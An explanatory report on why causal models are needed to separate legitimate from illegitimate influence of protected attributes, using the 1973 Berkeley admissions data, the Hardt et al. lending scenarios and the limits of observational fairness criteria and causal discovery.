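# Why causal models are needed to tell legitimate from illegitimate influence of a protected attribute

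## Group gaps, channels of influence and causal models

Law and common morality restrict how far a university, employer or lender may treat people differently by protected attributes such as race, sex or religion. When groups that differ in a protected attribute are admitted, hired or given loans at different rates, the size of the gap does not show how it arose. Part of it may come through something the decision-maker is allowed to consider, such as the department a student applied to. Part may come from the attribute itself or a proxy for it, such as a name. Causal fairness analysis tries to separate these parts by modelling how the decisions come about. Its standard example is a set of admissions records from the University of California, Berkeley.

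### The Berkeley admissions data

Berkeley's graduate departments decided on 12,763 complete applications for autumn 1973, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. They admitted about 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Science, 1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined whether the applicants' sex had influenced the decisions. They deliberately started with the naive calculation they expected most people to make. If men and women had had equal chances of admission, the university would have admitted 277 more women. Chance alone would almost never produce a shortfall that large.

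The faculty of each department largely decide whom to admit, so the next step was to look for the departments responsible. Of the 101 departments, 16 either had no women applicants or had rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four had admitted fewer women than chance would readily explain, with a total shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted fewer men than chance would readily explain, with a total shortfall of 64 men. The search therefore found almost no departments that could account for the large deficit of women across the campus.

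The six largest departments show the same puzzle on a smaller scale. They admitted 44.5 percent of men (1,198 of 2,691) and 30.4 percent of women (557 of 1,835), according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. Their records are included as a practice data set with the statistical programming language R. The breakdown below is from *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page based on a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves.

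| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Overall, the admission rate was 14 points higher for men than for women. Yet women had the higher rate in four of the six departments, by 20 points in department A, and men led by only three or four points in the other two, C and E. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to different departments. Departments A and B admitted more than 60 percent of their applicants, and just over half of the men applied to one of them, compared with only 7 percent of the women. The rest of the women applied to departments that rejected about two-thirds of their applicants or, in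 F, nearly all of them. According to the University of Pennsylvania calculation, if both sexes had distributed their applications in the same way and each department had kept its admission rates for each sex, the average rates would have been 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An association in a whole population vanishes or changes direction inside its subgroups, or appears there when the whole shows none. This can happen because a group's overall rate is an average of its subgroup rates, weighted by how many of its members are in each subgroup. Two groups with different weights can therefore compare differently overall than they do within the subgroups. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, 50 percent of both treated and untreated patients recover, but treated patients have a higher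 recovery rate among men (61 against 57 percent) and among women (44 against 40). Berkeley is a less clear example, since two of the six departments do lean towards men. Bickel and colleagues invented a clearer one, with two departments that treat the sexes equally. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male applicants and half of its 200 female ones, while "social warfare" admits a third of its 150 male applicants and a third of its 450 female ones. Together, they admit 45 percent of the men and 38 percent of the women.

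Determining whether the overall or the departmental figures bear on discrimination takes more than arithmetic. Any way of splitting the applicants yields a set of rates, but those rates can be worthless. For instance, if applicants are split by whether they later enrolled at Berkeley, the admission rate among those who enrolled is 100 percent for both sexes, however the committees made their decisions. Splitting by department is sensible only because applicants are known to choose a department, which then decides whether to admit them. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes this point about Berkeley, stating that the causal relationship between department and outcome justifies conditioning on department.

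Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 percent of those to mechanical engineering, and across the campus, departments with a higher proportion of women among their applicants tended to be harder to enter. Bickel and colleagues therefore redid their calculation, working out how many women each department would have admitted at its overall rate. These numbers added up to 1,433, but the departments had admitted 1,493 women. The surplus of 60 is small but more than chance would readily produce. In the four previous years, the same method gave differences of 25 or fewer in either direction, all well within the range of chance.

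They concluded that the gap came from earlier stages of education, not from discrimination by the admissions committees, which seemed to them fair on the whole. Women were "shunted by their socialization and education" into fields that were more crowded, less well funded and often poorer in job prospects. Preparation in mathematics was one of the main factors in this sorting, because the departments that required more of it were easier to enter.

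The article acknowledges two limits on that conclusion. The comparison assumes that the men and women who applied within a discipline were equally well qualified, which the article does not test. A sum over departments can also hide biases that cancel out. If machismatics wrongly rejected 50 women and social warfare admitted 50 too many women, the total would be zero.

The data thus raise the questions of how much of the gap comes from the choice of department, how much comes from committees responding to the applicant's sex, and which of these influences, if either, would be wrong.

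### The case as three equations

The 1975 article defines "bias" and "discrimination" separately, though people often use the words interchangeably. Bias is a pattern of association between the decision and the applicant's sex that is too strong to put down to chance. Discrimination is a decision influenced by the applicant's sex when sex is immaterial to their qualifications. A table of counts is enough to check for bias, but it doesn't show whether sex influenced the decision. A causal model adds the missing information by stating who or what influences what.

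In the Berkeley case, A is the protected attribute (the applicant's sex), Y is the outcome being compared between groups (admission), and M is the department. M is a mediator, a variable that A influences and that in turn influences Y. A chain of such influences from A to Y is called a channel, or path, and this case has two, one directly from A to Y and one through M. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) observes that a comparison of overall admission rates includes both channels. A comparison within each department includes only the direct one.

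A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that determine the variable's value from its direct causes and background factors. The background factors cover everything the model does not spell out, and they follow a probability distribution, so their values vary from person to person. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) write the standard version of the case as three such equations in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. The equations are given below in this report's notation, with interpretations of the background factors adapted from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022).

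| Equation | What it determines | Background factor |
|---|---|---|
| A = f_A(U_A) | Sex | U_A: biological chance |
| M = f_M(A, U_M) | Department | U_M: the applicant's own inclination towards a field |
| Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y) | Admission | U_Y: the impression the applicant makes at interview |

Each f is a rule that the model may leave unspecified. The order of the equations and the direction in which they are read both matter. The second equation means that sex is one cause of department and that choice of department does not affect sex, which is a stronger claim than that the two are associated.

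The causal graph is the diagram of the model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: A → M, M → Y and A → Y. As Plečko and Bareinboim stress, the arrow A → Y only allows for the possibility that the admission rule uses sex, so a committee that ignored sex entirely would still fit the graph. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption, because it rules an influence out. Some of these assumptions are safe here, such as the absence of an arrow from Y to M, because the decision comes after the application.

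Bhadane and colleagues also assume that the three background factors are independent of one another. Knowing an applicant's inclination towards engineering, for example, would not help in guessing the impression they made at interview. This means that no two variables in the model have a common cause outside it. A common cause is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. A later section discusses the serious question of whether department and admission at Berkeley have a common cause.

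Plečko and Bareinboim also fill the equations with numbers. They simplify to two kinds of department, science (M = 1) and arts and humanities (M = 0), with A = 1 for men and 0 for women. Each background factor is a random number, any value between 0 and 1 being equally likely. The rules are:

- A = 1 if U_A is below 0.5.
- M = 1 if U_M is below 0.5 + 0.2 × A.
- Y = 1, that is, the applicant gets in, if U_Y is below 0.1 + 0 × A + 0.7 × M.

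Under these rules, 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science. Science admits 80 percent of its applicants, and the humanities admit 10 percent. The admission rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 59 percent, for men and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 45 percent, for women. The model matches the real gap of 14 points but not the real admission rates, which were 44.5 percent for men and 30.4 percent for women. Because the coefficient of A in the third rule is zero, the committees in this invented university ignore sex, and the whole gap comes from the choice of department.

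### Observing a value and setting it

The equations let us distinguish between looking at the applicants who are men and asking what would happen if an applicant were a man. Everyday language conflates these two operations.

Looking only at the men means conditioning on A = 1. The model generates applicants from its three equations, unchanged, and only those with A = 1 are kept. The share of them who get in is P(Y = 1 | A = 1), which can be estimated directly from a table of real counts. Setting A to 1 is an intervention, written do(A = 1). It replaces the first equation with "A = 1" for every applicant and leaves the other two equations and all background factors unchanged. The share of all applicants who then get in is P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)).

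A woman with U_M = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5 shows how conditioning on A = 1 differs from intervening to set A = 1. Women apply to science only if their U_M is below 0.5, so she applies to the humanities, where she is rejected because admission requires a U_Y below 0.1. Conditioning on A = 1 excludes her from the calculation. The intervention keeps her, with the same inclinations and the same interview, and changes only her sex. The cut-off for science is now 0.7, so she applies to science and is admitted because her U_Y is below the required 0.8. Although no committee in the model takes sex into account, changing A changes her result through M.

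Over the whole population, the two operations give the same answer here. If we set everyone to A = 1, 59 percent get in, which is also the rate observed among men. The two rates match because the background factors are independent, which makes the men in the model a representative sample of the population's inclinations and interviews.

Conditioning on a protected attribute and intervening on it no longer give the same result when the attribute and the outcome share a common cause. Suppose that the protected attribute is religion, and that half of the applicants to a university grew up in a region with good schools. Of these, 80 percent belong to the religion A = 1, compared with 20 percent of the applicants from elsewhere. The university admits 70 percent of applicants from the favoured region and 30 percent of the others, and religion plays no part in its decisions. Conditioning gives an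 admission rate of 62 percent for members of the religion (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30) and 38 percent for everyone else, a gap of 24 points. Intervening to set everyone's religion does not change where anyone grew up, so the admission rate is 50 percent whether religion is set to A = 1 or A = 0. The 24-point gap will appear in any large sample, but none of it is an effect of religion on admission.

In the Berkeley table, where the mediator M is the department a person applied to, department A admitted about 64 percent of its applicants. Under do(M = department A), all 4,526 people in the table would apply there, and the admission rate would be about 70 percent. The rate rises because department A admitted 82 percent of women and 62 percent of men, and women made up only 12 percent of its real applicants but are 41 percent of the people in the table. The 70 percent figure is right only if people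 sent to the department would be admitted at the same rate as those of their own sex who chose it. The department would also have to keep its admission rates unchanged with nearly five times its usual number of applicants, which no real department could do. An intervention in a model holds every other equation fixed by definition, but whether the world would hold them fixed has to be checked case by case.

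### What the channels are and which are acceptable

The Berkeley data raise a causal question and a normative one. The causal question is what the channels are and how much of the gap each accounts for. It has an answer whether or not anyone knows it, and records, experiments and knowledge of how committees work provide evidence about it. The normative question is which channels the university may allow to influence its decisions, and answering it requires a value judgement.

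People can agree on either question and disagree on the other. Two readers may both accept that the whole 14-point gap arises through the choice of department. The first thinks a committee shouldn't correct for what applicants want to study, and sees nothing wrong. The second thinks the forces that steer women towards crowded fields are themselves unjust, so a result that passes them on is unfair even if every committee was scrupulous. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* allows for the second view. So did Bickel and colleagues, who wrote that their finding about the committees did not deal with "politically or morally defined null hypotheses" and gave no grounds for thinking the rest of the educational system free of bias. Two other readers may agree that only a committee's own response to sex would be wrong, but disagree about whether there was any. More evidence could settle this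 second dispute, but not the first.

The word "explain" causes much confusion. Saying that department choice explains the gap can mean that the gap arises through that channel, or that the gap is therefore excused. The three equations can support only the first claim.

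## Why the same data can come from a fair and an unfair process

The three equations for Berkeley came from knowledge of how universities work, not from the table of counts. Most of the fairness tests that researchers have proposed for automated decisions take the simpler approach of checking for discrimination using the records alone. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call such tests observational criteria in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. An observational criterion depends only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables, that is, on how common each combination of values is.

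Lending is a standard example. A lender gives each applicant a score, R, and lends to people whose score is above a cut-off. The outcome Y is whether the applicant repays, and the score is the lender's attempt to predict it. Demographic parity requires R to be independent of the protected attribute A. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(loan | A = 0) = P(loan | A = 1)

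Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equalized odds. It requires R to be independent of A among people with the same Y:

P(loan | A = 0, Y = y) = P(loan | A = 1, Y = y), for each value y

Under equalized odds, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so do people who would default. Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by picking good borrowers in one group and careless ones in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender who foresaw every repayment perfectly and lent only to people who would repay would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds.

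### The argument in three steps

The case against relying on such criteria is short:

1. The joint distribution of the recorded variables fixes the result of every observational criterion.
2. Two processes can produce the same joint distribution even though only one of them sends A's influence along an objectionable path.
3. Every observational criterion therefore gives the same result for both processes, and none can separate the fair one from the unfair one.

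The first step is true by definition, and the third follows from the other two, so the argument depends on the second. Collecting more data does not help distinguish the two processes, because they share the same joint distribution and a larger sample only gives a better estimate of it. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, leaves sampling error aside for a similar reason and treats the whole population as known.

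The invented university from the previous section admits 59 percent of men and 45 percent of women because more men apply to science. Another university could have no departments and a committee that admits the same percentages because it prefers men. If the records contain only sex and admission, they are identical for the two universities. Kilbertus (2021) likewise notes in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that Berkeley's data on sex, admission and, say, test scores could come from a process in which sex influences the decision directly, or from one in which it influences only the choice of department.

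The obvious remedy is to record the department, but missing columns are not the whole problem. Hardt and colleagues constructed a harder case in which adding columns to the data does not help.

### Two lenders with the same records

Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios, Scenario I and Scenario II, which this report calls the profiling scenario and the wealth scenario. In both, A and Y take the values −1 and 1 (Y = 1 means that the applicant repays), and half of the applicants belong to each group.

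In the profiling scenario, 88 percent of group A = 1 and 12 percent of group A = −1 repay, following the rule P(Y = 1 | A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2A)). The lender also sees X2, a summary of the applicant's past financial activity. X2 equals Y plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so reliable payers tend to have higher values. Y has to stand for lasting reliability with money here, because a future repayment cannot affect past activity. The most accurate score the lender can compute is R* = A + X2, which uses group membership explicitly.

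Bayes' rule shows why the best score is this simple sum. Before the lender looks at X2, the odds that an applicant repays are exp(2A) to 1. Any given value of X2 is exp(2 × X2) times as likely to come from someone who repays as from someone who defaults, so seeing it multiplies the odds by that amount. The new odds are exp(2A + 2 × X2), or exp(2R*), and therefore

P(Y = 1 | R*) = 1/(1 + exp(−2R*))

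Two applicants both have X2 = 0, a value equally likely for good and bad payers. The one from group A = 1 has a score of 1, which means an 88 percent chance of repaying. The other has a score of −1 and a 12 percent chance. Their financial records are the same, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from their group.

In the wealth scenario, repayment depends only on the applicant's wealth, X3. The chance of repaying is 1/(1 + exp(−2 × X3)), and the best score is R* = X3. An applicant with a wealth of 1 (the units are arbitrary) has an 88 percent chance of repaying and one with a wealth of −1 has a 12 percent chance, whichever group they belong to. The groups differ in wealth. For 88 percent of people in each group, wealth is drawn from a bell curve centred on 2 if A = 1 and on −2 if A = −1. For the other 12 percent, it is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.

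These two processes have the same joint distribution of A, Y and R*. One can check this in three parts:

- The groups are of equal size in both scenarios.
- Within each group, the scores have the same distribution. For A = 1 in the profiling scenario, the score is 1 + Y + noise. Since 88 percent of this group have Y = 1, 88 percent of the scores come from a bell curve centred on 2 and the rest from one centred on 0, exactly like wealth in the other scenario.
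- At any given score, the chance of repaying is 1/(1 + exp(−2R*)) in both scenarios and for both groups.

Multiplying the three parts gives the joint distribution, so nothing is left that could differ. Suppose that both lenders approve everyone with a score above 0, which means everyone who is more likely to repay than not. The equations then give these approval rates for either lender:

| Share approved | A = 1 | A = −1 |
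|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 92% | 8% |
| Applicants who repay | 98% | 50% |
| Applicants who default | 50% | 2% |

Both lenders violate demographic parity by the same 84 points and equalized odds by the same amounts. Both satisfy another popular criterion, which requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. No observational criterion is satisfied by one lender and violated by the other.

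Correcting the scores to satisfy equalized odds makes the lender in the profiling scenario stop using group membership and the lender in the wealth scenario start using it. Hardt and colleagues show that the most accurate such score is R* − A in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario this is X2, so the lender relies on the financial record. In the wealth scenario it is X3 − A, so the lender subtracts a point from the score of everyone in the group A = 1 and adds a point for everyone in the group A = −1. Of two applicants with a wealth of 0.5, the one in the group A = 1 now has a score of −0.5 and is refused, while the one in the group A = −1 has a score of 1.5 and gets the loan. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". Some people would welcome it as a remedy for unequal wealth, and others would object.

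Giving an auditor more columns does not help either. The profiling lender can add a column containing A + X2, and the wealth lender can add one containing X3 − A. Both files then hold A, Y, X2 and X3, with the same joint distribution. The profiling lender measured X2 and calculated X3, while the wealth lender did the reverse, but an auditor cannot tell from the data which column was calculated.

### Unresolved discrimination

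Hardt and colleagues showed that two intuitively different cases could look the same in the data, but they did not formally define the difference. Kilbertus and colleagues did so using causal graphs. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute A influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if it is not resolving and a directed path (one whose arrows all point forwards) leads from A to it without passing through a resolving variable.

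At Berkeley, a direct arrow from sex to admission would be unresolved discrimination. The path from sex through department to admission would be too, unless one accepts department as a resolving variable. The definition therefore needs a causal graph and a value judgement about the variables in it, and a joint distribution provides neither.

Suppose that people accept both wealth and repayment itself as resolving variables. The two lenders then come apart:

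| Score | Profiling scenario | Wealth scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, R* | Unresolved discrimination, because A enters the score directly | None, because A's influence passes through wealth |
| Corrected score, R* − A | None, because A's influence passes through repayment | Unresolved discrimination, because A enters the score directly |

Theorem 1 of Kilbertus and colleagues generalizes this. Given any joint distribution over A, Y and some features, no observational criterion can in general determine whether the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if everyone agrees which variables are resolving. The same holds for the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. The proof gives structural equations for two graphs based on the scenarios above and shows that R* is the most accurate score in both. A part-by-part comparison shows that the two joint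 distributions are identical, although R* exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one of the graphs.

The words "in general" limit the theorem to showing that some distributions leave the question open. This is enough to rule out a criterion that always works, but it does not show that every real data set leaves the question open.

The theorem also relies on variables measuring what their names suggest. The profiling lender could store A + X2 in a column, falsely label it "wealth" and take the score from that column. In a causal graph drawn from the labels, every path from A to the score would then run through a resolving variable. The joint distribution would be the same as if the column measured wealth.

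With the right choice of resolving variables, the definition gives causal counterparts of the two statistical criteria. If no variable is resolving, it forbids every directed path from A to the score, which is close to what people often take demographic parity to mean. If only Y is resolving, A may influence the score only through the true outcome, which is the intuition behind equalized odds. The causal and statistical versions can still give different results. In the earlier example of religion and regional schools, there was no directed path from A to the score, but the 24-point gap violates demographic parity.

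### Whether the data can reveal the graph

A joint distribution does contain some evidence of causal structure. Suppose that sex influences admission only through department, and that no two variables share a hidden common cause. Men and women must then have the same admission rate within each department, which means that sex and admission are conditionally independent given department. Finding this independence in the data would be evidence that no arrow runs directly from sex to admission. Causal discovery algorithms search a data set for independences and draw the graphs that fit them.

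The independences among variables sometimes identify a single causal graph, but several graphs may imply exactly the same independences, in which case they are called Markov equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives an example in which X, Y and Z are all associated with one another, but X and Z become independent given Y. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, and X ← Y → Z all fit this pattern. If instead X and Z are independent overall but become associated given Y, only X → Y ← Z fits.

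The data can leave open the direction of an arrow that matters for fairness. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a causal discovery algorithm on Adult, a widely used set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The algorithm linked gender and occupation but could not determine which way the arrow points. If gender influences occupation, occupation is a mediator and can carry some of gender's influence on income. If occupation influences gender, or at least how people perceive it, occupation carries none of that influence. Most people would reject the second reading because of what they know about gender and jobs, not because of anything the algorithm found in the data.

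Monjezi and colleagues also simulated data from the two equivalent graphs and trained models on each set. Leaving out some of the features widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by up to 0.15 with one graph, but narrowed it in every case they tried with the other. This result is less relevant than it looks, because a gap in true positive rates is an observational quantity and would be the same if both simulations had reproduced the same distribution. The difference must come from the equations they fitted to each graph, or from chance.

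Discovery algorithms of this kind also assume faithfulness. A distribution is faithful to a graph if every independence in the distribution follows from the graph's arrows rather than from the particular strengths of the influences. *The three faces of faithfulness* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2016) describes this as the most controversial assumption in one of the main frameworks for causal inference.

Faithfulness fails when two paths cancel out. Suppose that 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science, as in the invented university, but the chance of admission is now 0.2 − 0.14 × A + 0.7 × M, where A = 1 for men and M = 1 for science. Men gain from applying to science more often but lose 14 percentage points in every department for being men. Overall, the university admits 55 percent of each sex, so sex and admission are independent and demographic parity holds exactly, although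 sex influences the decision along two paths. An algorithm that assumed faithfulness would conclude that sex had no influence at all. A university could produce this cancellation deliberately by adjusting its decisions until the overall rates matched.

As Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge, the two graphs in Theorem 1 are not Markov equivalent. If both distributions were faithful to their graphs, the independences would distinguish the scenarios and the proof would fail. The scenarios can share a distribution only because each contains an independence that its graph does not imply. In the profiling scenario, A and Y are independent given R*, even though A influences Y directly. In the wealth scenario, A and the corrected score are independent given Y, even though A enters the score directly.

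Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such violations are not unusual when someone has designed the predictor, because the decision-maker chooses the equation for the score, while the other equations in a causal model describe how the world works. In the example, a score that makes the best possible use of A already contains all the information A provides about repayment, so A adds nothing once the score is known, whatever the repayment rates of the two groups. Likewise, a lender who builds a score to satisfy equalized odds deliberately makes it independent of A given Y.

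The match between the scenarios therefore depends less on the special numbers than it may seem. For any optimal score that uses group membership, we can construct a wealth scenario with the same distribution of A, Y and the score by giving wealth the score's distribution in each group and letting repayment depend on wealth as it depends on the score. An auditor who examined the profiling lender's records would find that A and Y are independent given the score. Assuming faithfulness, the auditor would naturally conclude that group membership affects repayment only through whatever the score measures. That describes the wealth scenario, so the auditor would wrongly clear the profiling lender.

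The auditor could try to avoid this by leaving out every designed quantity and testing only the raw measurements. That is sensible, but identifying which columns are raw measurements again requires knowledge of the process.

In many discrimination cases, an auditor has no independences to use, even when assuming faithfulness is justified. The Berkeley graph, for example, implies none because it connects every pair of variables. Its three arrows can point in six ways without forming a loop, and all six graphs fit any joint distribution of three variables. Time order rules out most of them for sex, department and admission. It helps less if A is religion and M is the neighbourhood where someone lives, because people may move to be near others of their faith or adopt the faith of their neighbours.

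Stronger assumptions about the equations can narrow the set of candidate graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the distribution determines a unique graph if the variables are continuous, the equations are linear, and the independent background factors are not normally distributed. For categorical variables such as sex, department and admission, the data cannot distinguish between Markov-equivalent graphs without some assumption about the form of the equations. Allowing for hidden common causes adds more candidate graphs.

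Algorithms also disagree. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the Adult records. One drew a direct arrow from sex to salary along with several indirect paths. Another drew a direct path from sex but none from race. The third, which allows for hidden common causes, could not confirm a path to salary from sex, race or age. Zanna and colleagues warn against concluding that race has no influence just because one method found no path from it.

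An algorithm and a person disagreed in a similar way in a study of 299 heart failure patients. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared a graph drawn with an expert's help and one learned from the data. All but one of the variables that carried gender's influence on death in the expert's graph were sources of spurious association in the learned graph. The estimates were too imprecise to say much about the size of the effects, but the change in the variables' roles does not depend on them.

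### How far the conclusion reaches

In general, we cannot determine from data alone whether a protected attribute influences a decision along an objectionable path. We also need causal assumptions, though these may be modest. For example, if a committee was not told the applicants' sex and nothing in the files revealed it, we can rule out a direct arrow from sex to the decision.

Data can also prove a causal model wrong. A graph with a missing arrow implies certain independences, even without assuming faithfulness. Suppose someone claims that sex influenced admission at Berkeley only through the choice of department, and that there were no hidden common causes. Each department should then have admitted men and women at the same rate, apart from chance. Department A had 933 applicants, and its 20-point gap in favour of women is far too large to be chance. At least one part of the claim must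 therefore be false, though the table does not show which. Experiments can reveal more than records can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a series of interventions can always uncover the complete graph if there are no hidden common causes.

Measures of disparity are still useful despite this argument. Zanna and colleagues value statistical criteria because these criteria measure a gap without requiring a full explanation of how it arose. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds and also demonstrated its limits, recommend it as a way to find concerns that need further scrutiny. They don't think that satisfying it proves a system is fair or that violating it proves a system is unfair.

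"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" applies its fairness criterion to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When everyone faced the commonly used cut-off of 620, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. The gap could come from features that act as stand-ins for race, from real differences in wealth, or from both. It is a good reason to investigate what goes into the score and what influences those inputs, because we need that evidence to tell these explanations apart.

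## Why comparing people with equal qualifications is not enough

Most people who look for discrimination look beyond the overall gap between two groups. They compare people who are alike in the factors a decision-maker is allowed to use, such as credit history or choice of department, and treat any remaining gap as discrimination. Bickel and colleagues did this when they compared admission rates within departments instead of across the whole campus.

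Most studies of discrimination make this comparison with a regression. The analyst fits an equation that predicts the decision from the protected attribute and the legitimate factors, known as controls. The attribute's coefficient measures the gap in decisions between otherwise similar people. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, put the number of such studies in the hundreds, in fields from education to policing. If the controls have only a few categories, the analyst can instead calculate the gap within each category and average the results.

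Researchers in fair machine learning took up the same idea. Some early work divided the gap in a data set into an "explainable" part, which arises because the groups differ in a legitimate factor, and a remainder, which a fair model should not reproduce. Conditional demographic parity turns the comparison into a criterion. It requires equal rates among people with the same value of the legitimate factor M:

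P(Y = 1 | A = 0, M = m) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m), for each value m

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a paper on European non-discrimination law, applies this criterion to Berkeley and concludes that the apparent bias disappears after conditioning on department.

Conditional parity is still an observational criterion, so the argument of the previous section applies to it, but it often gives the right answer. In the invented university where more men than women apply to science, it finds no gap within either kind of department, and the committees there do ignore sex. It succeeds because no unrecorded factor influences both department and admission, and none influences both sex and admission. Under those conditions,

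P(Y = 1 | A = a, M = m) = P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), do(M = m))

The admission rate among women who chose science is then also the rate that all women would have if they applied there. Any gap between men and women within science is caused by the committee's decisions. The analyst also needs records that cover the right people, and must control only for factors that are proper grounds for the decision.

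### A penalty that the departmental rates conceal

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to a university with two departments, and half of each sex are strong candidates. All the strong women apply to the selective department, and all the weak women apply to the other. A quarter of the strong men and a quarter of the weak men apply to the selective department, and the rest apply to the other. The selective department admits 80 percent of strong men, 40 percent of weak men and 60 percent of strong women, and it would admit 20 percent of weak women if any applied. The other department admits 80 percent of its applicants, regardless of sex or strength.

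| Applicants | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective department, strong | 50 | 40 (80%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Selective department, weak | 50 | 20 (40%) | 0 | – |
| Selective department, all | 100 | 60 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Other department, all | 300 | 240 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Both departments | 400 | 300 (75%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |

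An auditor whose records contain sex, department and decision, but not strength, sees only the last three rows. Men's overall admission rate is five points higher than women's, but the rates are equal within each department, so conditional parity holds exactly. The whole gap seems to arise because more women apply to the selective department. Yet every woman who applies there has a 20-point lower chance of admission than an equally strong man.

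The penalty is invisible because all the women in the selective department are strong and only half the men are. Strength adds 40 points there, so this difference gives the women a 20-point advantage, which the penalty exactly cancels. Without the penalty, the department would have admitted 160 women instead of 120, and the overall admission rates would have been 80 percent for women and 75 percent for men.

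Comparing men and women within the selective department makes its treatment of women look 20 points better than it is, whatever the size of the penalty, so the problem does not depend on the exact balance in this example. If the penalty were 10 points, women would appear to have a 10-point advantage.

A rival model produces the same joint distribution of sex, department and admission. In this model, a quarter of the men and half of the women apply to the selective department, for reasons unrelated to strength. That department admits 60 percent of its applicants, the other admits 80 percent, and neither considers sex or strength. But if everyone applied to the selective department, it would admit 60 percent of each sex in the rival model, compared with 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women in the original.

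In the causal graph of the original model, arrows run from sex and strength to department, and from strength to admission. Sex and strength are independent among all applicants, but they are associated among people who chose the same department, as two causes of a common effect usually are. If an intervention sent everyone to the selective department, strength would be equally common in both sexes there, but it is not equally common among those who chose that department. Bickel and colleagues assumed that men and women within a discipline were equally qualified. In this model, the sexes are equally qualified across the university but not within each department, because both sex and strength influence which department people choose.

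If the records included strength, the auditor could compare strong men with strong women and would see the penalty. Bickel and colleagues mentioned Graduate Record Examination scores and undergraduate grades as ways to check their assumption, but thought the practical difficulties were enormous.

A rough measure of qualifications can mislead as well. Suppose that the men in a firm are more experienced on average, that pay depends only on experience, and that the firm records only an approximate rating of experience. Among men and women with the same rating, the men will still tend to have more experience and so higher pay. Birnbaum (1985) argued that such imperfect correlations can produce sex gaps without any sex bias. Such correlations also make men look better qualified than women on the same salary. If women instead have higher average qualifications than men on the same salary, this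 explanation fails, and the case for bias is stronger.

### Kruskal's objection and the 2025 reanalysis

In an exchange printed in Fairley and Mosteller's *Statistics and Public Policy* (1977), the statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that controlling for department leads to wrong conclusions if some other factor affects both the choice of department and the decision. He gave state of residence as an example. Californians might favour different departments from other applicants and also face a different standard of admission. Bhadane and colleagues, who recount the exchange, suggest technical skill in a particular field as another such factor. As far as they know, nobody who used Berkeley as an example in the later fairness literature had dealt with an unobserved factor of this kind.

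Their own reanalysis allows for any number of hidden common causes of department and admission. They still assume that sex shares no hidden cause with either of the other variables, that no arrow runs backwards in time, and that the way applicants entered the data set does not distort it. They ask whether, under these assumptions, the records can rule out a model with no arrow from sex to admission.

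If that arrow is missing, sex is what statisticians call an instrumental variable. It influences the choice of department, affects admission only through that choice, and has no common cause with admission. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed in 1995 that data from such a model must satisfy certain inequalities. For each department m,

P(M = m, Y = 1 | A = man) + P(M = m, Y = 0 | A = woman) ≤ 1

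and the same must hold with the sexes exchanged. The reasoning is short. If sex has no direct effect, each applicant's background factors settle whether department m would admit that person, whatever their sex. Men who applied to m and got in all belong to the group it would admit. Women who applied to m and failed all belong to the group it would turn down. Because sex is independent of the background factors, each group makes up the same share of men as of women, and the two shares add up to 100 percent. The recorded shares cover only the people who actually applied to m, so they cannot add up to more.

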